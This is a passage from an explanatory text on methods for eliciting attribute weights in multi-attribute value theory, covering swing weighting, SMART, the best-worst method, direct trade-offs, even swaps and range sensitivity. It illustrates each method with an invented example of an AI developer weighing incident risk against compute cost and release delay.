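However, judging how big something is differs from judging how much one wants it. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) make this distinction in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. They argue that in a task like weighting, researchers can check whether answers conflict with one another, but have no objectively correct value to compare them with.

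In the 2022 experiment, Rezaei and his co-authors studied real preferences instead. They asked 146 people at universities in Tehran, nearly all from management and industrial engineering, to choose between rapid-transit bus, ordinary bus, taxi and metro for a fixed journey across the city. Participants saw how each option performed on cost, time, pollution and comfort, then weighted those attributes with each method, in random order. About 55% gave scores below 50 in SMART, compared with about 17% in swing weighting.

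The weights differed accordingly. On average, the most important attribute got 0.420 in SMART and 0.362 in swing weighting, while the least important got 0.068 and 0.128. If safety were the most important attribute in a developer's analysis and delay the least, these average weights and the ranges from the invented example would make a percentage point of risk worth about 49 weeks of delay under SMART and 23 under swing weighting.

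Anchoring may not explain all of that gap, because people answer different questions under the two methods. A person can reasonably think that time matters most in general and still care less about the difference in time between these four ways of travelling. Rezaei and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing only the 108 people who put the same attributes first and last under both methods. The remaining participants, about a quarter of the total, changed which attribute they put first or last, and that change may matter more to a decision than a shift of 0.06 in a weight.

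The theory also has a flaw. To prove that SMART spreads weights more widely than swing weighting, Rezaei and colleagues assume that SMART scores fall short of a person's true scores, and that the proportional shortfall shrinks as importance rises. Under that assumption, SMART would give the most important attribute more than its true weight, but they conclude that both methods give it less. Anchoring on the 10 points given to the least important attribute suggests instead that the proportional shortfall grows with importance. SMART would then underweight major attributes, as they conclude, but the proof that it spreads weights more widely than swing weighting would no longer hold.

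The claim that swing weighting flattens weights therefore rests on the estimation experiment, the clustering of scores near 100, and the plausible guess that people judge values as they judge sizes. If the guess is right, the expert in the example has probably set her two 50s too high, and overstating each by three points is enough to make Package P lose when it should win. If she had given the 100 points to compute cost, the bias would have inflated the weight on safety instead.

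Anchoring can also affect the value functions, before anyone asks about weights. The example assumes these functions are linear, but to find a curved one, an analyst often suggests a starting level and asks which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best. In an experiment with 320 people, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* found that this starting level changed the value functions and the total values of the options. According to Sun and colleagues, the bias shrank when the analyst added an opposite starting point or offered none. They also report anchoring in the direct trade-off method, where it comes from the choice of reference attribute.

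### The best-worst method

Rezaei's own remedy is the *best-worst method*, which he proposed in 2015. The expert picks the most important attribute (the "best") and the least important (the "worst"). She then rates how strongly she prefers the best attribute to each of the others, and each of the others to the worst, on a scale from 1 (equal preference) to 9 (extreme preference).

The analyst then looks for weights that fit both sets of answers as closely as possible. In the linear version, that means finding the smallest ξ for which

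|w_B − a_Bj w_j| ≤ ξ and |w_j − a_jW w_W| ≤ ξ for every attribute j

where the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. Here w_B and w_W are the weights of the best and worst attributes, a_Bj is the expert's answer when she compares the best with attribute j, and a_jW is her answer when she compares j with the worst. Suppose she prefers safety to cost by 2, safety to delay by 4, and cost to delay by 3. These answers conflict, since 2 times 3 is 6 and not 4. The closest fit gives safety 0.56, cost 0.31 and delay 0.13, with ξ at about 0.06.

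Rezaei and colleagues argue that comparisons with the best attribute tend to give the best and worst attributes too much weight, while comparisons with the worst tend to give them too little, so using both should cancel much of the bias. Among the 84 participants who put the same attributes first and last under all three methods, the average weights were as follows.

| Attribute | Swing weighting | SMART | Best-worst method |
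|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

The best-worst method clearly gives the top attribute more weight, but its weight for the bottom attribute does not differ significantly from SMART's. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that its weights should be less biased because it spreads them out more than the other two methods, which compress them. But a wider spread is not necessarily more accurate. If the true average weight for the top attribute were 0.45, SMART would be the closest of the three. They concede that the method might overcorrect and that stronger support for their conclusion would need further research.

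The response scale could account for some of the spread. Picking the middle of a scale from 1 to 9 means that one attribute is worth five times another, while picking the middle of a scale from 0 to 100 means that it is worth twice as much. A fairer test would repeat the estimation task, where the true sizes are known, with all three methods. Like SMART, the best-worst method, as Rezaei and colleagues describe it, compares attributes rather than swings, so an analyst who uses it has to add the ranges to the questions to avoid the same fault.

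A developer can use opposite starting points without changing methods. After rating the swings down from 100, the expert can start again with the same ranges, giving the least valued swing 10 points and rating upwards. If the second round gives safety 40 points and cost and delay 10 each, her exchange rate has doubled to $160M. The analyst can then discuss the discrepancy with her, though it doesn't prove which answer is right.

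### Is the all-worst option too strange to judge?

Swing weighting starts from an option that nobody would choose. In the example, the developer has spent $60M on compute and waited 12 weeks, and the risk is still 2.0%. To make sense of this, an expert may imagine that the safeguards failed, and then answer a question about failed safeguards.

The strange starting point can also distort the answers of someone whose preferences don't fit the additive model. The head of product, for instance, would pay less to reduce risk when the release is late. The all-worst option is 12 weeks late, so swing weighting would tend to elicit her lower price, $16M per percentage point instead of $40M. The analyst might then apply that price to on-time releases.

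If an expert's preferences fit the model, the other attributes can be at any level, so the analyst can start from a more realistic option, such as Package P. The analyst could ask how much it would be worth to cut P's risk from 1.4% to 0.5%, its compute cost from $30M to nothing, or its delay from 4 weeks to none. An expert with the preferences in the example would give these improvements about 100, 42 and 28 points. The improvements cover 60%, 50% and 33% of the attributes' ranges, and dividing the points by these shares gives roughly 167, 83 and 83, the same two-to-one ratio as before. This division assumes linear value functions. If they are curved, the analyst would divide by the change in the value function's score instead.

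Pape also avoided starting swings from the worst levels. In the personnel study, each swing took an average organisation into the top 10% at making one kind of decision. The consulting firm that hosted the project later had clients rate the improvement from their department's current level to the level they wanted. People can picture such swings more easily, but they have to agree on what "average" means, and the resulting weights apply only to that part of the scale.

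Matthias Troffaes and Ullrika Sahlin went further in 2017 with a generalised method that includes swing weighting as a special case. The general idea is that any comparison between two options tells the analyst something about the weights, whether or not one of them is the all-worst option. If the expert prefers the baseline to Package P, for instance, then under the additive model

0.4 w_S < 0.5 w_C + 0.33 w_D

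where w_D is the weight on delay. With three attributes, two judgements of exact indifference are enough to fix the weights, provided that the second adds something to the first. If both comparisons trade the attributes in nearly the same proportions, a small error in either answer produces a large error in the weights. The all-worst option is artificial, but it avoids this problem because each question moves a single attribute.

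The expert may also be unable to give exact answers. In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, Sahlin, Troffaes and a crayfish specialist, Lennart Edsman, used a modified form of swing weighting that allows for this, working with upper and lower bounds instead of single values. They compared six plans for dealing with an invasive crayfish in Sweden, judging each by its damage to other life, how long that damage would last, its feasibility and its cost. The bounds were too wide to identify a single best plan, but they ruled out several of the plans that involved draining the water.

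## How does the direct trade-off method work?

In the direct trade-off method, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in their 1976 book, the analyst shows an expert two hypothetical options that differ on only two attributes. The expert adjusts the level of one attribute in one option until she has no preference between the two. Because she compares options instead of rating them, her answers don't depend on what she means by "half as valuable". But finding the point of exact indifference is difficult.

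### The questions

Sun and colleagues describe a version that begins by setting the ranges and ranking the swings, as in swing weighting. If the expert ranks the risk swing first, the analyst could continue as follows.

1. "Here are two releases, both 12 weeks late. The first has a 2.0% yearly chance of a severe incident and no added compute cost. The second has $60M of added compute cost. If its risk were also 2.0%, you would prefer the first."
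2. "Now lower the risk of the second release. At what level do the two become equally good?"
3. "Let's do the same for delay. Both releases now cost $60M. One is on time with a risk of 2.0%, and the other is 12 weeks late with a lower risk. How low would that risk have to be?"
4. "Go back to the first pair, and suppose that both releases are on time. Are they still equally good?"

The fourth question tests preferential independence, a test that the head of product would fail.

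Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen explain that the analyst needs the ranking first because, without it, the analyst might adjust the wrong attribute, and the answer could fall outside the range. For example, an expert who values the full risk swing at $150M can't match it by adjusting a cost that stops at $60M.

The wording of the question also matters. Keeney illustrates 12 important mistakes that people often make in trade-offs and suggests how to avoid them. "How much more should we spend on safety?" would be a poor question for this expert because it doesn't specify a measure of safety, a starting level or the size of the improvement. She would have to fill in all three, and the analyst wouldn't know what she had assumed.

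### From answers to weights

Call the two options x and y, and the two attributes on which they differ 1 and 2. Under the additive model, indifference between the options means that

w_1 v_1(x_1) + w_2 v_2(x_2) = w_1 v_1(y_1) + w_2 v_2(y_2)

All other attributes have the same level in both options, so their terms cancel and each answer gives the ratio of two weights. With n attributes, the analyst needs n − 1 answers, each adding a new attribute. These answers and the rule that the weights add up to 1 give n equations for the n unknown weights.

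Suppose the expert says that the second release would need a risk of 1.4%. She is then indifferent between "2.0% risk, $0" and "1.4% risk, $60M". On the linear value function for risk, 2.0% scores 0 and 1.4% scores 0.4, while $0 scores 1 and $60M scores 0. The equation becomes

w_S × 0 + w_C × 1 = w_S × 0.4 + w_C × 0

so w_C = 0.4 w_S. If the safety swing is worth 100 points, the cost swing is worth 40, compared with the 50 she gave it in swing weighting. The exchange rate follows directly from her answer, since $60M for 0.6 percentage points is $100M per point. Her swing ratings implied $80M.

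Keeping delay at the 50 points from swing weighting isolates the effect of this one answer. The weights are then 0.53 for safety, 0.21 for cost and 0.26 for delay, and Package P compares with the baseline as follows.

| Change from the baseline to Package P | Points from swing weighting | Points with the trade-off answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk falls from 2.0% to 1.4% | +40 | +40 |
| Compute cost rises from $0 to $30M | −25 | −20 |
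| Delay rises from 0 to 4 weeks | −16.7 | −16.7 |
| Total | −1.7 | +3.3 |

The same person should reject Package P according to her first set of answers but accept it according to her second. Neither margin is large, and the second is only $5M.

A slightly different answer would have reversed the result. If she had stopped at 1.25% instead of 1.4%, the cost swing would be worth 50 points, as before. At 1.3%, the two options would tie. Few people could confidently say that 1.4% makes the two releases equally good but 1.3% doesn't.

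### Why the value functions come first

The calculation used a score of 0.4 for a risk of 1.4%. This score assumes a linear value function, which the expert never confirmed. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that the trade-off method requires the value functions to be known over the whole range, and that it is the only weighting method they compared in which the shape of these functions affects the weights. The shape doesn't affect the weights in swing weighting because each swing runs from a score of 0 to a score of 1.

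A common way to find the curve is *midvalue splitting*. The analyst asks the expert for the risk level r at which she would give up as much of some other attribute to reduce the risk from 2.0% to r as to reduce it from r to 0.5%. That level scores 0.5. If her value function is linear, she will say 1.25%.

Suppose she says 1.4% instead, perhaps because she expects the developer's insurer to withdraw cover if the risk stays much above that level. A risk of 1.4% then scores 0.5, and her earlier answer gives w_C = 0.5 w_S. The cost swing is therefore worth 50 points, as in swing weighting. Her answers had looked inconsistent only because of the linear function.

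The correct curve also changes the conclusion about Package P. The drop to 1.4% is now worth 50 points, so the package comes out ahead by 50 − 25 − 16.7 = 8.3 points under both methods. The wrong curve had distorted the package's score in both methods and the weight in one of them.

Even with the wrong curve, the analyst would have the right price for lowering the risk from 2.0% to 1.4%, because the expert stated it herself. The error appears when the analyst extends that price to the rest of the range. With a linear function, a second drop of the same size, from 1.4% to 0.8%, would be worth another $60M. With the expert's own curve, drawn as a straight line between 1.4% and 0.5%, it would be worth only $40M. A developer choosing between Package P and a stronger package could therefore overpay by $20M for the stronger one. The analyst can make this error less likely by asking about changes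 close to those the real options would make.

A real person's answers show an effect of similar size. Sun and colleagues asked people to choose an apartment by rent (€1,500 to €600 a month), distance from work (15 to 5 kilometres) and distance from the shops (500 to 100 metres). One participant would trade a rent cut from €1,500 to €1,000 for the full improvement in commuting distance, and a cut from €1,500 to €1,200 for the full improvement in shopping distance. With a linear value function for rent, these answers would give weights of 0.53 for rent, 0.29 for commuting distance and 0.18 for shopping distance. The published weights, which use the participant's own value function, are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

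The method also needs attributes that can take any level within their range. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found this to be a problem for attributes such as job security. If an AI developer rated jailbreaks on a constructed scale with four described levels, an expert might need level 2.6 to reach indifference, and the scale would have no description for that level.

### Pricing out and even swaps

In *pricing out*, the analyst asks the expert directly how much money an improvement in another attribute is worth to her. For Package P, the analyst would ask how much she would pay to lower the risk from 2.0% to 1.4%, and how much to avoid a 4-week delay. If she says $60M and $25M, the package's risk reduction is worth $60M to her, and its total cost is $55M, with $25M for the delay and $30M for compute.

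Pricing out is quick, and for a single decision it needs no weights. But adding up prices assumes that each additional million matters as much as the one before. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also cite a 1991 experiment by Katrin Borcherding and colleagues in which the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from SMART, swing weighting or the trade-off method.

The even swaps method, which Keeney and Raiffa developed with John Hammond, uses trade-offs to simplify the list of options until the choice is obvious. The article *Even swaps* presents it as a way to handle objectives that come in different forms, from precise numbers to verbal descriptions. The expert changes one attribute of an option and adjusts another to compensate, so that the altered option is exactly as good as the original. Once all the options have the same level on an attribute, she can ignore that attribute. If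 one option is then at least as good as another on every remaining attribute, and better on at least one, she can discard the worse option.

In the invented example, two swaps are enough.

| Step | Baseline | Package P |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 2.0%, $0, 0 weeks | 1.4%, $30M, 4 weeks |
| Remove Package P's delay and add $25M to its cost | 2.0%, $0, 0 weeks | 1.4%, $55M, 0 weeks |
| Lower the baseline's risk to 1.4% and add $60M to its cost | 1.4%, $60M, 0 weeks | 1.4%, $55M, 0 weeks |

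Risk and delay are now equal, and Package P is $5M cheaper. The weighted sum gives the same result because both methods use the same exchange rates. With the rates from swing weighting, Package P would have ended at $50M and the baseline at $48M.

According to *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015), even swaps relies on an additive model but makes no assumption about the form of the value functions, and the expert never hears about them. She only has to make the trade-offs that the decision requires. This avoids the problem of assuming the wrong value curve, since every swap concerns levels that occur in the options or their altered versions.

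The method saves less work for a developer who expects to compare new packages every few months, because even swaps may require new questions for each package. With a set of weights and value functions, the developer can score a new package without further questions. The method also assumes that a compensating change always exists. Someone who believes that no amount of money makes up for a higher risk can't complete the second swap.

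### Which attribute does the expert adjust?

The analyst could have kept the risk of the second release at 1.4% and asked the expert to adjust its cost. If her preferences were fixed, she would say $60M, the figure in the original question, but people often give a different answer.

Philippe Delquié studied this problem in *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* (1993). John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker had earlier compared two ways of matching a gamble with a sure amount of money, adjusting either the chance of winning or the sure amount, and found that the answers conflicted. Delquié built on their work by investigating how far the form of the response causes such conflicts, including in trade-offs between attributes.

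His later article, *Bi-Matching* (1997), says that the bias gives more relative weight to the attribute a person adjusts. For example, an expert who has to answer in dollars gives more weight to cost. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic had called this effect *scale compatibility*.

For the developer, the bias could decide whether Package P wins. When the expert adjusted the risk, her answer implied $100M per percentage point. Suppose she adjusts the cost instead and stops at $45M. The same 0.6-point reduction is then worth only $75M per point. The cost swing rises from 40 points to 53, and Package P loses by 3.3 points instead of winning by 3.3.

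A manager who wanted to avoid expensive safeguards could get a lower value for safety by asking for answers in dollars, as pricing out always does. Anyone who reports an exchange rate should therefore also report which attribute the expert adjusted.

Delquié's remedy, bi-matching, has the person adjust two attributes together, so that neither is the sole response. A simpler check is to ask the question both ways and show the expert the two prices. If she can't choose between $75M and $100M, the analyst can treat the whole interval as her answer. The two options in the example tie at about $86M, which falls inside that interval, so the choice between them stays open, but the analyst can see that it depends on how the question is asked.

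### The apartment experiment

The choice of comparison attribute can also affect the weights. The expert usually compares every other attribute with the most important one, but she could use the least important one instead. Both methods would give the same weights if she were perfectly consistent. Sun and colleagues used the apartment choice to test whether they do.

The study recruited 440 people in six European countries through an online platform and kept 336 after removing those who didn't finish, gave answers outside the ranges, or gave identical midvalues throughout. Participants first ranked the three swings, and 85% put rent first. They then answered three trade-off questions. For someone who ranked rent first, commuting second and shopping distance last, the questions were as follows:

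- How far would the rent have to fall to match the full improvement in commuting distance?
- How far would the rent have to fall to match the full improvement in shopping distance?
- How far would the commute have to shorten to match the full improvement in shopping distance?

The first two answers give one set of weights, with the most important attribute as the reference, and the last two give another, with the least important as the reference. Sun and colleagues computed a third set from all three answers using the *best-worst trade-off method*, which Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei proposed in 2022. Like the best-worst method, it finds the weights that fit all the answers as closely as possible.

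The average weights were as follows.

| Attribute, by the participant's own ranking | Reference: most important | Reference: least important | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The middle attribute's weight shifted most, by 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.038 to 0.080). The most important attribute's weight shifted by 0.040 and the least important's by 0.019. Some individuals' weights shifted much more, and in the most extreme case the middle attribute's weight differed by 0.66 between the two references.

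Suppose the developer ranks safety first and cost second. With the ranges from the invented example, the average weights would give an exchange rate of $87M per percentage point when safety is the reference attribute and $67M when the least important attribute is.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the shifts would change decisions. They generated sets of five random apartments, none of which was better than another on everything, and ranked them with each participant's three sets of weights. The rankings from the two single references had an average Kendall correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association. If there were no ties, about 15% of apartment pairs changed order. This share is a better measure of the practical effect than the result Sun and colleagues emphasise, which is that the correlation is significantly below 1. That is a weak test, because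 any disagreement would pull the correlation below 1.

Their explanation is anchoring, in which people start adjusting from the worst level, such as a rent of €1,500, and stop too soon. Stopping too soon makes the commute look less valuable than it is when people adjust the rent to match the commute, and more valuable when they adjust the commute to match the shopping distance. The middle attribute therefore gets too little weight with the first reference and too much with the second, which is the pattern in the averages.

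Scale compatibility predicts the same pattern. Adjusting the rent in the first question should add weight to rent relative to commuting, and adjusting the commute in the third should add weight to commuting relative to shopping distance. The second question belongs to both sets, so it can't explain a difference between them. A researcher could separate the two explanations by starting the adjustment from the best level instead of the worst. Anchoring would then push the weights the other way, while scale compatibility would leave the pattern unchanged.

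The evidence that using both references removes the bias is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. The combined method reuses participants' three answers, and with three attributes the arithmetic almost guarantees that the combined weights for the top two attributes lie between the other two sets. The combined weight for the least important attribute always equals the one from the second set. A compromise between two biased numbers is a sensible precaution, but nobody knows whether the true weight lies in the middle. Whether the combined weight for the most important attribute differed significantly from the weight with the first reference also depended on the test. It did in a test that compared each person's own weights (p = 0.028), but not in an analysis of variance (p = 0.359).

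The third question is still useful for finding inconsistencies. In the invented example, cost is worth 40 points and delay 50, so an expert who adjusts the delay to match the full cost swing should shorten it from 12 weeks to 2.4. If she stops at 4 weeks, delay is worth 60 points instead of 50, and Package P ties with the baseline. The analyst would then know that the choice depends on which of her answers she revises.

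The extra work this check requires grows with the number of attributes. For n attributes, the usual procedure needs n − 1 answers and the best-worst trade-off method needs 2n − 3. With ten attributes, that is 9 answers versus 17. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show whether the combined method would still help when people have to make that many judgements.

### Asking only which option is better

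An expert who can't name the exact risk at which two releases are equally good may still easily say which of two releases she prefers. De Almeida, de Almeida and colleagues introduced the flexible and interactive trade-off method (FITradeoff) in *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models* (2016). It keeps the additive model but uses the partial information that such preferences give about the weights to find the best option in a given set. *A Summary on FITradeoff Method* argues that this takes less time and mental effort.

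Each preference limits the possible weights. Suppose the expert prefers "1.0% risk, $60M" to "2.0% risk, $0". With the linear value function, 1.0% scores 0.67, so the cost swing must be worth less than 67 points. If she also prefers "1.0% risk, 12 weeks late" to "2.0% risk, on time", the delay swing must be worth less than 67 points too. After each answer, a computer checks the remaining sets of weights, and the questions stop if one option is best under all of them.

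These two answers would be enough to judge a cheap package. One that lowered the risk to 1.4% for $10M and a one-week delay would gain 40 points and lose at most 17, so it would beat the baseline whatever the exact weights were. Package P could lose up to 56 points, so the analyst would need narrower limits to judge it.

Two more precise questions could settle it. If the expert prefers "1.35% risk, $60M" to "2.0% risk, $0", the cost swing is worth less than 43.3 points. If she prefers "1.2% risk, 12 weeks late" to "2.0% risk, on time", the delay swing is worth less than 53.3 points. Package P then gains 40 points and loses at most 39.4, so it wins. But the expert was indifferent at 1.4% risk in the cost comparison, and she now has to be sure of her preference at 1.35%. When two options are this close, FITradeoff requires nearly as much precision as the original method.

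The method also depends on the value functions, since the limits come from the scores of 1.35% and 1.2%. The expert does not have to adjust a level, but choosing can produce its own bias when one attribute is safety. The main advantage for a developer is that the expert faces difficult questions only when the decision is close, and can stop after a few easy answers when one package is clearly better.

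## What happens to the weights when the ranges change?

The cost range in the invented example stops at $60M. A team at the developer then proposes a much stronger package that would cost $120M, so the analyst extends the range. The expert's weights have to change, even though Package P is the same as before and she still values a percentage point of yearly risk at $80M, as her swing ratings implied.

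On the old range, Package P's $30M covered half of the cost swing and counted for 25 of the swing's 50 points. On the new range, it covers a quarter. If the expert still gives the larger swing 50 points, Package P's cost counts for only 12.5, and each dollar counts for half as much as before. To keep the weight of a dollar the same, the expert has to give the larger swing 100 points.

### The rule for adjusting a weight

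Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, derive the adjustment for any change of range. Let v_1 be the value function for attribute 1 on the old range and v_1′ the one on the new range. Both describe the same preferences, so for any two levels x and y that lie in both ranges, the old difference in score is a fixed multiple of the new one:

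v_1(x) − v_1(y) = T × [v_1′(x) − v_1′(y)]

T is the value of the new swing divided by the value of the old one. In the example, a drop in cost from $30M to $0 raises the score by 0.5 on the old range and by 0.25 on the new one, so T is 2. Multiplying both sides by the old weight w_1 gives the amount that this drop adds to an option's total. The new model adds the same amount only if the weight on v_1′ is T × w_1. The weights must still add up to 1, so the analyst divides each of them by the new sum:

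w_1′ = T w_1 / (T w_1 + 1 − w_1)

w_i′ = w_i / (T w_1 + 1 − w_1) for every other attribute i

The weight on cost rises from 0.25 to 0.4, while the weight on safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the weight on delay from 0.25 to 0.2. Someone who compared only the weights might conclude that the expert had become less concerned about safety. If several ranges change at once, each weight gets its own factor T_i, and the analyst again divides by the sum.

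With a linear value function, T is the ratio of the two lengths. With a curved one, T can be larger or smaller than that ratio. If the developer would have to borrow to pay anything above $60M, the second $60M might be twice as bad as the first. The full swing would then be worth 150 points, and T would be 3. The weight has to rise in proportion to the value that the longer range adds, which may not be proportional to the added length.

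Ward Edwards and H. J. Otway applied the rule in a 1977 evaluation of nuclear waste disposal sites. Experts had given weights for ranges that were often much wider than the differences between the actual sites, so Edwards and Otway recalculated the weights for the narrower ranges instead of asking the experts again.

### Package P on the wider range

The table shows what happens to Package P if the expert adjusts the cost swing fully, halfway or not at all. Safety stays at 100 points and delay at 50.

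| Cost range | Points for the cost swing | Exchange rate | Points lost to Package P's compute cost | Package P against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $60M | 50 | $80M per point of risk | 25 | −1.7 |
| $0 to $120M, full adjustment | 100 | $80M | 25 | −1.7 |
| $0 to $120M, half the adjustment | 75 | $107M | 18.8 | +4.6 |
| $0 to $120M, no adjustment | 50 | $160M | 12.5 | +10.8 |

A manager who wants Package P approved could therefore add a $120M package to the list, even though nobody intends to buy it. If the expert doesn't raise the weight on the cost swing enough, Package P wins.

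An opponent could do the reverse by widening the risk range, for example by adding a hasty release with a 3.5% yearly risk. This doubles the risk swing, but swing weighting always gives the most valued swing 100 points, so the expert has to halve the other two scores from 50 to 25. If she leaves them at 50, her exchange rate falls to $40M per percentage point, and Package P loses by 21.7 points.

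### The Range Sensitivity Index

Few people adjust exactly as the rule requires, and von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, introduced a measure of how close they come. Under the rule, widening the range of attribute 1 multiplies the ratio w_1 / (1 − w_1) by T. Write m for the factor by which a person's own weights change that ratio. The *Range Sensitivity Index* is

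RSI = (m − 1) / (T − 1)

The index is 0 for a person who ignores the new range (m = 1) and 1 for a person who follows the rule (m = T). A negative index means the weight moved in the wrong direction. In the example, the ratio for cost starts at 50 to 150, or 0.33, and should rise to 0.67. The expert who stops at 75 points raises it to 0.5, so her m is 1.5 and her index is 0.5.

### What people do when a range changes

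Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt ran two of the earliest tests. In the first, 24 psychology students used SMART to evaluate apartments and sites for liquefied natural gas plants, and were told to take the ranges into account. They then repeated the evaluations with one range changed. For example, the maximum number of break-ins near the apartments went from 20 a year to 15, or from 15 to 20. The 20 students who followed the instructions produced 40 pairs of weights. The weight moved in the right direction in 19 cases, moved in the wrong direction in 16 and stayed the same in 5. Only one of the 40 new weights was correct.

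The required changes were mostly small, so ordinary variation in the students' answers could have hidden some real adjustment. Errors in the students' revised weights changed which option was favoured in only 3 of the 40 cases. Package P is more vulnerable to such errors because it starts within two points of the baseline.

The second experiment used a simpler task and a larger change. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt told 69 students about a car buyer who considered fuel economy twice as important as how heavy the car was, given cars that did 10 to 30 miles per gallon. The students then had to imagine that an invention had doubled every car's mileage. The buyer's scores for mileage were linear, so the ratio of the weights should have changed from two to one to four to one. Of 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 answered no and 5 gave the correct new weights. The researchers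 told the other students that the weights had to change and asked in which direction and by how much. Among those who gave usable answers, 14 changed the weights in the wrong direction and 7 in the right one.

Some of those 14 may have been thinking about fuel bills. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons on a 100-mile trip, but going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A driver who cares only about fuel should therefore halve the ratio, to one to one. The task supplied linear scores, which ruled out this reasoning, but the example shows that a longer range can be worth less than a shorter one.

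In later experiments, people adjusted their weights only partially when the ranges changed, and the amount depended on the method. Von Nitzsch and Weber compared direct ratio judgements, in which people state how many times more important one attribute is than another, with a regression procedure, which infers the weights statistically. People adjusted too little under both methods, but their weights came closer to the rule under the regression procedure.

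*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three weighting methods in two experiments. One task concerned job offers with salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of holiday. People who rated importance directly gave holiday about the same weight whether its range covered 10 days or 20. With swing weighting and the direct trade-off method, the weight rose with the wider range, but by less than the rule required.

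*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the index values from these experiments and from a third, reported in *Range effects in measuring attribute importance* (Gedenk and Sattler, 2009). The last two columns of the table show the result of applying each value to the invented example, with the cost range doubled to $120M.

| Study and method | Range Sensitivity Index | Exchange rate | Package P against the baseline |
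|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, direct importance | 0.12 | $143M | +9.3 |
| von Nitzsch and Weber, both methods | 0.17 to 0.75, mean 0.34 | $119M at the mean | +6.6 at the mean |
| Gedenk and Sattler | 0.07 to 0.73, mean 0.34 | $119M at the mean | +6.6 at the mean |
| Fischer, swing weighting | 0.62 | $99M | +3.1 |
| Fischer, direct trade-off | 0.63 to 0.78 | $98M to $90M | +3.0 to +1.1 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | $80M | −1.7 |

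Package P should lose, but it does so only if the index is above 0.87. People scored lower than that under every method in the table. Those values come from other attributes and other range changes, so an AI expert's index could differ.

### Why the method matters

Fischer proposes that people take ranges into account to the extent that the task makes them compare value across attributes. Someone who rates the importance of safety can answer without looking at the range. In swing weighting, she at least has to picture two improvements side by side. In the direct trade-off method, she has to find the drop in risk that makes up for a given cost, which she can hardly do without using the numbers.

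In 1984, Thomas Stewart and Daniel Ely used swing weighting on the results of pollution controls and also found that people adjusted their weights far too little. They suspected that the weights expressed general attitudes towards the criteria instead of specific trade-offs. Fischer and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1987 about people who gave emissions too much weight as a proxy for illness.

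*An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight in the analytic hierarchy process* (Lin, 2013) provides a later test. In the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method, people compare attributes in pairs and judge how much more important one is than the other. Lin used a version in which people evaluate the options before the attributes, which might draw their attention to the ranges. Even so, the resulting weights, like those from direct ratio judgements, responded significantly less to ranges than weights from swing weighting or trade-offs, as Fischer's explanation predicts.

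If the explanation is right, an analyst might do even better by giving no ranges. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, points out that the direct trade-off method still fixes the range of one attribute, and that people can respond too weakly to that range. In a 1996 study, he and Joshua Greene asked people to name both sides of the trade-off, such as a yearly tax increase and a percentage loss of new national park land that would be equally bad. This reduced the insensitivity further. The AI expert could similarly name a drop in yearly risk and a compute bill that she considers equally important. If she chose 0.5 points and $40M, the analyst would get her exchange rate, $80M per point, without showing her a range.

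A method with a better index can still be biased in other ways. Fischer also found that the trade-off method gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. In their apartment experiment, Sun and colleagues found that the choice of reference attribute also shifts the weights.

### When no range effect is the right result

Monat also counts an experiment by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron (1991) as evidence that people ignore ranges, because the range made no difference in five of its six parts. Baron's own account leads to a different conclusion. Participants rated whole options, such as purchases that differed in price and travel time, and the researchers used the ratings to work out how much money made up for an hour of travel. That exchange rate should stay the same when the range changes, so in those five parts people did what the theory requires. A 1976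 experiment by Levin, Kim and Corry, in which students judged other students' performance from two exam grades, may be a similar case, although Monat lists it as another failure to account for ranges.

The sixth part of Beattie and Baron's study used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, and there the range did affect the answers. Participants had no other way to tell whether ten points was a lot. An executive who has never worked with attack success rates is in much the same position. She may judge a drop of 5 percentage points to be large if the range covers 10 points and small if it covers 50. She needs the range less when she judges an amount in dollars.

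Ratings of whole options do not always give stable exchange rates, so analysts cannot rely on them to avoid the problem of ranges. Barbara Mellers and Alan Cooke found in 1994 that ranges affected such ratings, even for an attribute as concrete as an apartment's distance from campus. Baron then found that exchange rates also depend on the size of the amounts involved. On average, people would pay about $16 to save an hour's travel when planning to buy a $90 CD player, but about $29 when planning to buy a $270 television. Similarly, $30M might seem a smaller sacrifice to a developer with a $2B compute bill than to one with a $200M bill, even if both could buy the same things with the money.

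An attribute's weight can depend on how many levels people see as well as on the range those levels cover. Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink (2001), in *Range And Number-Of-Levels Effects In Derived And Stated Measures Of Attribute Importance*, tested five measures of importance and found that the range affected all of them. One was conjoint analysis, which infers weights from people's judgements of whole products. Adding two intermediate levels to an attribute changed its conjoint weight about as much as tripling its range, although the extra levels don't change the value of the swing. An analyst who shows five levels of cost and only three of risk could therefore accidentally raise the weight on cost.

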